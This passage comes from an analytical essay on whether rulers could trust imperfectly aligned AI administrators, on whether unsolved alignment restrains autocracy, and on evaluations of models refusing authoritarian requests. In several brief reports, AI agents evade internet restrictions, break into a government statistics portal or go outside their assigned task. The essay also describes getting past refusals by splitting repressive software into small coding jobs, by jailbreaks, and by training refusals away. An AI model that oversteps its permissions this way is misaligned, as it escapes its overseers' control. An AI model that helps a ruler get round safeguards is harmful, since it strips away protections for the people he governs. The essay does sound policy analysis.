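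So far that advantage looks real, at least for faults that people have noticed. The activity in AISI's July exercise lasted up to four days before a security alert, and staff stopped it within an hour of finding it. Mint reports that when an OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. By contrast, China's inspectors took years to bring charges against Zhang Youxia. But an AI agent can do a great deal in two and a half hours, and nobody knows how long undiscovered faults last.

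### Which decisions to hand over

A ruler can hand over some decisions and keep others. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when it makes sense to delegate to an agent whose goals differ from one's own. It considers how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its reach, meaning which options and problems it has access to.

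Working through one of their examples shows how differing values can outweigh better information. A box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and the principal can open it and take what is inside or leave it shut and get nothing. If she decides for herself, she always opens it and gains 2 on average. Her agent has a hint that rules out one of the two wrong values. If he shared her tastes, using his hint would raise her average to 2.33. But he values every prize at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens a box that she would leave shut if she had the hint, or the reverse. Her average with him is 1.92, slightly less than she gets by deciding for herself.

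Herrmann and colleagues call it universal delegation when a principal is willing to hand over any decision whatever. Even if ruler and machine had identical values, this would require what they call total trust. For any quantity *X* and any threshold *t*,

*E*(*X*, given that the machine expects at least *t*) ≥ *t*,

where *E* is what the ruler himself expects. If he learned that the machine expected a harvest of at least 20,000 tonnes, he would have to expect at least 20,000 too, and he would have to trust it in the same way about everything else.

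The condition is stricter if the ruler and the machine may have different values. For every pair of actions, the machine must prefer whichever one the ruler would prefer if he knew exactly what the machine believed and wanted. Roughly speaking, a single disagreement breaks the condition, because there is some possible decision in which the two would choose differently. A machine that agreed with the ruler about canals, taxes and the price of bread, but would rather have his son on the throne, would not meet it.

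A ruler needs much less from an agent who handles only one kind of decision. He can estimate the expected harm from each candidate's mistakes across the problems likely to arise in that work, and choose the candidate with the lowest total. An AI that would prefer his son as ruler can still be the best available judge of fishing permits. The comparison is harder when the AI is more capable than an official, because it may have access to better options and also to much worse ones.

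The calculation assumes agents with consistent beliefs and preferences, which Herrmann and colleagues accept is rarely true of neural networks. A more serious problem for a ruler is that the machine may act outside the work he gave it. AISI's agents went outside their task, and Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and read files that weren't public. If a machine that issues fishing permits can get into the police network, the ruler has given it more power than he intended. To limit what he delegates, he needs separate networks and credentials, which don't depend on the machine behaving well.

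### Licences, tax audits, censorship and soldiers

The table gives rough judgements about whether officials or AI systems would serve a ruler worse in four kinds of government work. It assumes an autocracy with fairly corrupt officials and AI systems somewhat better than today's.

| Work | Average loss | Worst case | Detection | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence processing | Officials worse | Machine worse | Officials worse | Officials worse |
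| Tax audits | Depends who instructs the machine | Machine worse | Officials worse | About equal |
| Censorship | Officials worse | Machine worse | About equal | About equal |
| Command of security forces | Unclear | Equally bad | Unclear | Often impossible with either |

The case for replacing officials with AI is easiest to make for licence processing. Suppose officials decide 10,000 of 100,000 applications wrongly each year, mostly because of bribes, while the AI usually gets 3,000 wrong, but in one year out of 20 a fault makes it get about half wrong. It would still average 0.95 × 3,000 + 0.05 × 50,000 = 5,350 mistakes a year. The ruler can cancel a bad licence, and he can try the AI in one city before using it in the rest. Applicants will complain if it wrongly turns them down, but not if it wrongly approves them, so he should check the approvals. He should also exclude licences for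 explosives.

In tax audits, much depends on who can instruct the AI. A corrupt human auditor takes a bribe in private, and both he and the taxpayer have reasons to keep quiet. An AI auditor has no use for a bribe, but a minister could tell it not to audit his cousin's firms. The experiments by Köbis and colleagues suggest that it might well comply, though the log would record the instruction. Because the treasury can usually collect missing tax later, a ruler who controls the instructions and has someone outside the finance ministry read the logs could tolerate quite a few mistakes.

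An AI censor can read every post, which human censors can't. Its mistakes on ordinary days do the ruler little harm, because he can restore a post that it wrongly deleted. Mistakes in a crisis are harder to undo, because he can't make people forget a video of soldiers refusing to fire, and a model trained in quiet years may not recognise the danger in the first hour. He could let the AI handle routine posts and have people ready to take over in a crisis, though they would need regular practice. If he rents the model, he also accepts limits set by its vendor that he can't renegotiate. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) makes this point about commercial systems generally.

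Command of the security forces is different because one failure can end the ruler's career. He would lose the same thing in a coup by officers as in a coup by a machine, so his choice depends on which is less likely. He can't find that out by trial and error. Herrmann and colleagues warn that trial and error becomes a less useful way to learn whom to trust as the stakes rise.

A disloyal AI administrator might also be more dangerous than a disloyal general, who needs other officers to follow him, because it might be able to lock the ruler out of his own command network without anyone's help. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a simulated company network in every run they completed. AISI had hardened the network against intruders and planted no weakness in it. GPT-6.2's median run took 15.4 hours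 and cost $168. However, the models' safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The models were also following instructions, so the result is evidence of their ability but not of whether they would be loyal.

Even if the ruler lets only people move troops and make arrests, an AI could schedule patrols, track ammunition and compare the commanders' reports. He would still depend on his generals, but he would know more about what they were doing.

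### Who gains from an imperfect machine

The best argument for replacing officials with AI is that the officials are so bad. If a ruler's governors steal a third of the grain, he would be better off with an imperfectly aligned machine that loses less than a third, as long as he can notice and undo its mistakes, which he can in most government work. Herrmann and colleagues note that people already hand their savings to advisers who charge fees they would rather not pay, because the advisers' skill more than makes up for the difference in aims. If the ruler waited until researchers solved alignment, he would put up with years of theft to avoid a smaller loss.

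A ruler who fears one fatal failure can accept all of this and still refuse. Let *s* be what the machine saves him each year, *δ* the amount it adds to his yearly chance of losing power, and *V* what staying in power is worth to him. He gains from the machine only if

*s* > *δ* × *V*.

In the grain province, the machine saves 10,500 tonnes in an ordinary year. If the ruler values staying in power (*V*) at a million tonnes, he should accept the machine as long as *δ* is below about 1%. If losing power would mean execution, *V* may be ten million tonnes, which lowers the limit to about 0.1%. He would need around 2,850 years without a disaster to be 95% confident, from experience alone, that *δ* is below that lower limit. Staged tests are much quicker, but he may learn little from them if the machine recognises that it is being tested. Copies of one model can also all fail at once.

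But officials can also overthrow a ruler, so *δ* may be negative. Suppose the officers commanding a ruler's guard have a 10% chance of overthrowing him each year, and a machine in their place would have a 4% chance. Replacing them would raise his chance of staying in power for ten years from 35% to 66%. This ruler should accept the 4% risk, even though a secure monarch with a loyal guard would find it intolerable.

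The rulers with the most to gain from AI administrators are therefore those whose officials steal and whose officers might rebel. They are also likely to be among the least able to check the systems they get, because a state that can't stop its governors from stealing grain will probably struggle to hire good engineers or to stop them from taking bribes.

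## Whether unsolved alignment holds back AI-run autocracy

A ruler who can't check whether an AI administrator is loyal has good reason to keep it away from his guard, and he may lose power if he doesn't. The difficulty of alignment therefore seems to limit what an autocrat can do with AI. The argument runs as follows:

1. A ruler who wants to govern through machines for long needs them to be ruler-aligned.
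2. Nobody can yet make such machines reliably.
3. Rulers will therefore hold back from AI-run government, or weaken themselves if they go ahead.
4. So unsolved alignment acts as a check on autocracy, although nobody designed it as one.

Harari thinks AI could become the uncontrollable subordinate that autocrats fear most. A review of his book *Nexus* in the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald describes this as an alignment problem for totalitarian regimes. Harari comes close to the accidental-check argument when he advises the Putins and Maduros of the world not to rush.

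In *Misalignment or misuse?*, the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) support the first premise. They argue that operators can't use an unaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) to set up a totalitarian dictatorship, because it won't reliably carry out their plans. They define AGI as AI that surpasses humans in virtually all cognitive capacities.

### How reliable a repressive machine has to be

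An autocrat may need loyal machines to rule through them, but much repression doesn't require machines to be loyal. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, report that *Financial Times* journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Presumably, a filter on top of the model had caught the answer. The censorship worked even though the model hadn't learned to protect Xi.

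Suppose 10,000 people a day ask a chatbot for something the regime forbids. The model refuses 90% of them, and a separate filter catches 90% of the remaining answers, so 100 people get what they asked for. If the model and the filter fail on some of the same requests, the number might be 500, which would still worry few autocrats.

The police can also make do with imperfect tools. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, AI is useful for confirming the identity of someone the state already suspects, but far less reliable at picking out unknown dissidents among millions of people. Even a poor system frightens people who believe it works. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. The bluff may stop working once people have seen enough of the system's mistakes.

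A regime can also use several narrow AI systems instead of one that does everything. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which examines how AI systems already in use advance authoritarian control, concludes that fragmented systems are a risk that has received too little scrutiny. One tool might read posts, another recognise faces and a third issue travel permits. None of these tasks requires a choice between the ruler and a usurper, so it hardly matters which one the tools would favour.

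A defender of the accidental check can reply that the first premise concerns lasting rule through machines, which takes more than routine repression. A ruler with capable but unreliable machines will keep his soldiers and police, and depend on them as before. This is a good reply, but it makes the check much narrower, because unsolved alignment may keep a ruler dependent on soldiers and police without preventing him from using AI for repression.

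### Whether the obstacle is temporary

AI companies are working hard to make the second premise false, partly because customers want products that follow instructions. If they succeed, a ruler could use their methods too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that designers can use alignment techniques to overwrite a system's existing goals, and that a dictator may coerce designers into doing this.

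An autocrat might get only part of the alignment he wants. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, in which a system's goals match its principal's current goals, from dynamic alignment, in which they continue to match as the principal changes his mind. Suppose engineers align an AI administrator with a ruler who is at war with his neighbour. If the ruler then makes peace and wants to sell the neighbour grain, a statically aligned system may keep preparing for war and treat the peace treaty as an obstacle. An autocrat who plans to rule for decades needs dynamic alignment, which also allows longer and more sophisticated misuse.

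Even a temporary obstacle can help the ruler's subjects, because dictators die and some totalitarian governments have softened over the decades. If an autocracy has a 3% chance each year of ending or becoming much milder, a ten-year delay gives it a 26% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰) of doing so before the ruler has AI that reliably obeys. The delay could also last longer than engineers expect if new models keep getting harder to monitor, as happened with GPT-6 Astra. However, the regime can still use less reliable tools during those ten years to jail the people who might have changed it.

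### Rulers who go ahead anyway

Unsolved alignment will hold rulers back only if they recognize the danger. An AI that misgeneralizes can serve well for years, and a deceptive one would do so deliberately. Rulers learn about the AI mostly from engineers who want their project to continue and ministers who have promised results.

A ruler who understands the danger may still automate his army because of a rival. Suppose an army of unreliable machines adds two percentage points to his yearly risk of losing power, but facing a neighbour's automated army without one would add five. He is then better off deploying the machines. His neighbour can reason the same way, and each may end up with an army he doesn't trust. Forethought expects armed forces to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but thinks competition could easily lead them to rush adoption.

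A ruler may also fear people more than machines, which is reasonable if his guards are more likely than an AI to overthrow him. An unreasonable ruler may not compare the two risks at all. In an account of Harari's views, CleanTechnica (2024) describes a paranoid dictator who gives a fallible AI unlimited power, including the power to launch nuclear strikes. Paranoia should make a dictator cautious about AI, but it could make him reckless with AI if he mostly fears his generals.

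Some governments have restricted AI. Russia's draft experiment kept it away from state secrets, and China tests public chatbots before release. But these limits apply to paperwork and chatbots rather than command of the army, and they don't show what either government would do in a war.

Under the third premise, reckless rulers will weaken themselves. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow that anyone else will be better off.

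### Who suffers when the machine fails

According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Iran's regime responded to the protests that began in 2022 by installing AI street cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but many women kept breaking it. In January 2026, the cameras couldn't stop millions of people from protesting across all 31 provinces. The regime then survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

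Iran's cameras were more ineffective than misaligned, and they weren't AI administrators. But the case shows why a ruler's technical failure may not protect his subjects. If his machines don't control people, he can go back to having people shot, as long as he still has men willing to do it.

Failures in ordinary administration can also hurt subjects much more than the ruler. Suppose a drought hits the grain province and a fault in the AI administrator strands 10,000 tonnes of relief grain at a port. The capital has two years' supply in its granaries, but the villages have only two weeks'. The ruler loses some tax revenue, while the villagers starve and may be too weak or frightened to punish him for it.

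Some faults do help the ruler's subjects, as when an AI censor misses a post or a detector misses a dissident. In November 2022, China's surveillance system, which Anastasopoulos and Lian describe as tuned to identify individuals, struggled to contain nationwide protests against Covid controls. The government eased the controls within weeks, though it detained some of the protesters. But whether a fault helps or harms subjects is largely luck, and a faulty detector can just as easily flag thousands of people who have done nothing.

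### Three restraints on a ruler

The accidental-check argument concerns AI systems that nobody can align. A ruler may also face AI systems that refuse orders because their developer has aligned them to its own rules, and people who refuse because they think an order is wrong or too dangerous to obey. All three obstruct him, but they protect different people, and he can remove them in different ways.

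| Restraint | Why the order fails | Whom it tends to protect | How a ruler removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines nobody can align | The machine pursues something else | Nobody in particular | Waits for better techniques |
| Machines aligned to their developer | The developer trained the machine to refuse | Whoever the developer meant to protect | Uses another model, retrains it or hides his purpose |
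| People who refuse | Conscience, sympathy or fear of blame | Often the victims | Watches people more closely or replaces them |

When people disobey a dictator, their disobedience may be a good thing, because they have interests of their own that matter morally and a dictatorship usually harms those interests. This reason doesn't apply to a machine that strands relief grain because of a training fault. The analogy hides this difference when it is drawn from the ruler's side, where a coup and a clerk who deliberately loses a list of names both count as alignment failures, and better alignment always seems an improvement.

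### Models that refuse

Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* measured how often models refuse to help with authoritarian projects. Its 138 scenarios were inspired by historical authoritarian methods, such as building a mass surveillance system or spreading disinformation. Some involve companies instead of governments, such as a firm using its customers' data to find and target its critics. The prompts came in six levels of difficulty, from open requests to innocent-looking programming jobs.

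In March 2026 Hall tested five models without special instructions from an operator. Other AI models scored each response from 1 to 5, in rotation so that none graded itself. A score of 4 or 5 meant the model had refused or meaningfully resisted the harmful part of the request.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. When Hall spread a request over several turns, Claude and GPT-5.4 still resisted every time, Grok resisted much less, and DeepSeek complied with everything.

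At the hardest level, almost all of this resistance disappeared. Hall gave the models small programming jobs in software plainly meant for repression or manipulation, and all five did nearly everything he asked. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning its purpose. Claude once declined to improve code for identifying political dissidents and disrupting their activities, but Hall calls such refusals very rare.

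A ruler's engineers could therefore, without much cunning, get a model to build a surveillance system that it would never agree to build as a whole. They could split the work into a few hundred repairs and improvements and request them one by one. They might not even intend to deceive the model, since programmers normally work this way. Köbis and colleagues found similar behavior with tax returns, where models readily complied when people asked less openly for something dishonest.

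These results are limited because Hall had not yet checked the AI judges' scores against human ones, and he tested only the public versions of the models. He couldn't learn what somebody with special access inside a government or an AI company might get from a model. In *Free Systems trains Claude directly*, he reports that Anthropic now uses the test to train and evaluate its models, under the name "Undermining liberal democracy", and that Claude Opus 4.8 does better on it. He wants new scenarios that developers haven't seen, because a model trained on a test may improve at the test more than at what it measures. He also concedes that the head of an AI company or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's guardrails.

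An autocrat can choose a model that refuses less often. According to *The Alignment Tax*, a blog post from Live in the Future, the test later covered 20 models, of which Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of requests and Llama 4 Maverick refused none. The post is a weak source for the exact figures, but Hall's own results already showed a wide gap between developers. A regime with an open-weight model can also train the refusals away. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a tiny amount of further training can overwrite behaviour of this kind. Refusals therefore restrain a regime most when it rents its AI from a developer who objects to repression.

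It's also unclear whether models *should* refuse. Hall gives the case against refusing. A request to "streamline content moderation workflows" could come from a legitimate administrator or a repressive one, and the model often lacks the information to tell which. If it refused everything someone might misuse, it would be useless to most institutions, and private companies would be overruling elected governments.

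The last objection is weak when the government isn't elected. But the company still has to decide which governments deserve obedience, and it may have customers in both democracies and autocracies. Hall answers that models must first be able to recognise what they are helping to build, and that laws and contracts can then settle how they should respond. That would help most where independent courts can enforce the contracts.

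### Officials who refuse

Maria Nagawa argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians can't perfectly observe what officials prefer or do. This hidden information and hidden action cause the ruler's agency losses, but they also let officials show mercy, as when a governor hides grain from a ruler who would let the province starve.

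AI surveillance threatens officials' independence even if they all keep their jobs. Nagawa wants governments to update the laws that protect this independence. That is worth doing in a democracy, but in an autocracy the ruler would have to pass a law that restrains himself.

Replacing officials goes further, because it removes the person who might have refused. The machine doesn't have to be well aligned to have this effect. Suppose an order to fire on a crowd has to pass through five officers, each with a 20% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the order has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of getting through. If the ruler replaces all five with a machine that departs from his wishes 5% of the time, that chance rises to 95%.

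The officers also refuse because of what the order is, so they are more likely to refuse a massacre than a parade. The machine may fail equally often at either, and its 5% of failures could include firing on a crowd that the ruler wanted to spare. A regime can therefore lose the people who would have refused without gaining a machine it can trust, leaving its subjects exposed to both the ruler's cruelty and the machine's faults.

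Replacing officials with AI would be hard to reverse. *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025), about the use of AI in the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive, says that swapping one AI for another is much easier than firing and replacing tens of thousands of officials. New leaders who wanted to undo their predecessor's policies might welcome this ease, and so might their successors with worse intentions. Each could redirect the whole government without persuading anyone who works in it.

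Freestone argues in *The perennial alignment problem* that people have political leverage when their rulers need them. In ancient Athens, the ordinary men who rowed the warships had political power because the city couldn't defend itself without them. Oil has the opposite effect, and Freestone cites the political scientist Michael Ross's observation that oil-producing states are 50% more likely to have autocratic rulers. "A king who needs your harvest needs you, a king with a pipeline doesn't," he writes. An AI workforce could similarly free a ruler from needing people to run the government. Unsolved alignment may be an accidental check on such a ruler, but it doesn't restore the leverage people lose, because he may be able to manage without them even if he can't fully trust his machines.

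### Whether to solve alignment

If unsolved alignment did restrain autocrats, solving it would remove the restraint. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a wider trade-off in which a misaligned AGI might take power from everyone, while an aligned one might let a few people dominate everyone else. They think many current alignment techniques, to the extent that they work, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

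Ball and Hackemann think people are already misusing such techniques. They cite reports from 2024 that China's internet regulator made developers prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts for their models to refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A developer elsewhere might use the same kind of list to stop a model from explaining how to make a bomb. They also say Elon Musk's company changed Grok to suit his political views, apparently by rewriting the hidden instructions the model reads before each conversation. This method takes almost no computing power, but it is crude, and Grok praised Hitler after one instruction to be more "politically incorrect".

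Someone very worried about these dangers might want to stop alignment research altogether. Ball and Hackemann describe a libertarian version of this view, which treats jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) as a kind of "freedom insurance". A citizen can use a jailbreak to get banned history out of a censored chatbot, much as people use private networks to get past internet censorship. But the secret police can also use jailbreaks to get help from a model that would otherwise refuse them.

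Ball and Hackemann reject halting work on alignment. Reported suicides have already involved badly aligned chatbots, and criminals can do more harm with a model that has no safeguards. The danger grows as AI systems act with less supervision. A halt might also do little to hinder censorship, since a government can ban foreign models, as China has done.

A rough calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose alignment research would cut the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 4%, but raise the chance of a lasting AI-run dictatorship from 5% to 8%. If *T* is how bad the takeover would be and *D* how bad the dictatorship would be, the research is worth doing when

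6 × *T* > 3 × *D*, which means *D* < 2 × *T*.

With these invented figures, someone who thinks the two outcomes equally bad should support the research, but someone who thinks the dictatorship three times as bad should oppose it. Nobody knows the real probabilities. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung likewise say that alignment techniques may be worth using even if they inevitably increase misuse, depending on how much each risk changes. An AI takeover would hurt an autocrat's subjects as well as everyone else, so leaving alignment unsolved is a dangerous way to protect them.

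The trade-off may be milder for some kinds of research, though it is unlikely to disappear. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour work on robustness, which makes a system behave consistently under unfamiliar or hostile inputs, and on AI control, which aims to limit the damage a system can do even if it is misaligned. Both seem less useful for giving a machine new goals. But a ruler would still want them, because robustness would stop a rival from talking his AI administrator into a coup, and control would let him use a machine he doesn't trust.

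Another possibility is to align AI with everyone instead of its operator. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that, in principle, a system that gave weight to everybody's interests would have no outsiders to harm. But whoever controls the system could use the same techniques to give it narrower goals. Safety researchers often want systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them, which also makes them easier to redirect for someone who takes control. Making the goals permanent has its own risk. A commenter on Forethought's report considered coups a fundamental problem for systems that do what their operators intend, but thought that giving AI good values would be no better, because the choice seems irreversible and nobody is wise enough to make it.

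### Who can direct the machines

If the same technique can serve a parliament or a dictator, much depends on who can use it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that social measures can often lower the risk of either misuse or takeover without raising the other. Slowing a race between companies or countries gives everyone more time to find faults and make rules. Independent risk assessments and clear liability for harm could also reduce both risks. They think social conditions matter more for misuse than for a sudden takeover, since society could do little to stop a sufficiently powerful machine once someone had released it.

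Forethought's proposals are more specific. It says developers should write rules against helping with coups into their models' specifications and their contracts with governments, and audit their models for secret loyalties. They should also have security strong enough to stop even senior executives from getting a version without guardrails. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup.

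Forethought wrote these proposals for democracies, though it thinks many of the principles apply more widely. The proposals work by dividing control while several people still have some. A president who wanted to remove the safeguards would have to overcome legislators, courts and companies, and might never try without an opportunity. Forethought adds that powerful people have a reason to agree to such rules early, because none of them yet knows who would end up in control.

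An established autocrat has less reason to agree. Buying from several suppliers can protect a democracy from its president, but an autocrat might do it to protect himself from his generals and engineers. Outsiders keep some influence over him if he rents his AI, because a foreign developer can refuse to supply a version without safeguards. They have much less influence once he has a capable model on his own servers and engineers who will train it as he likes.
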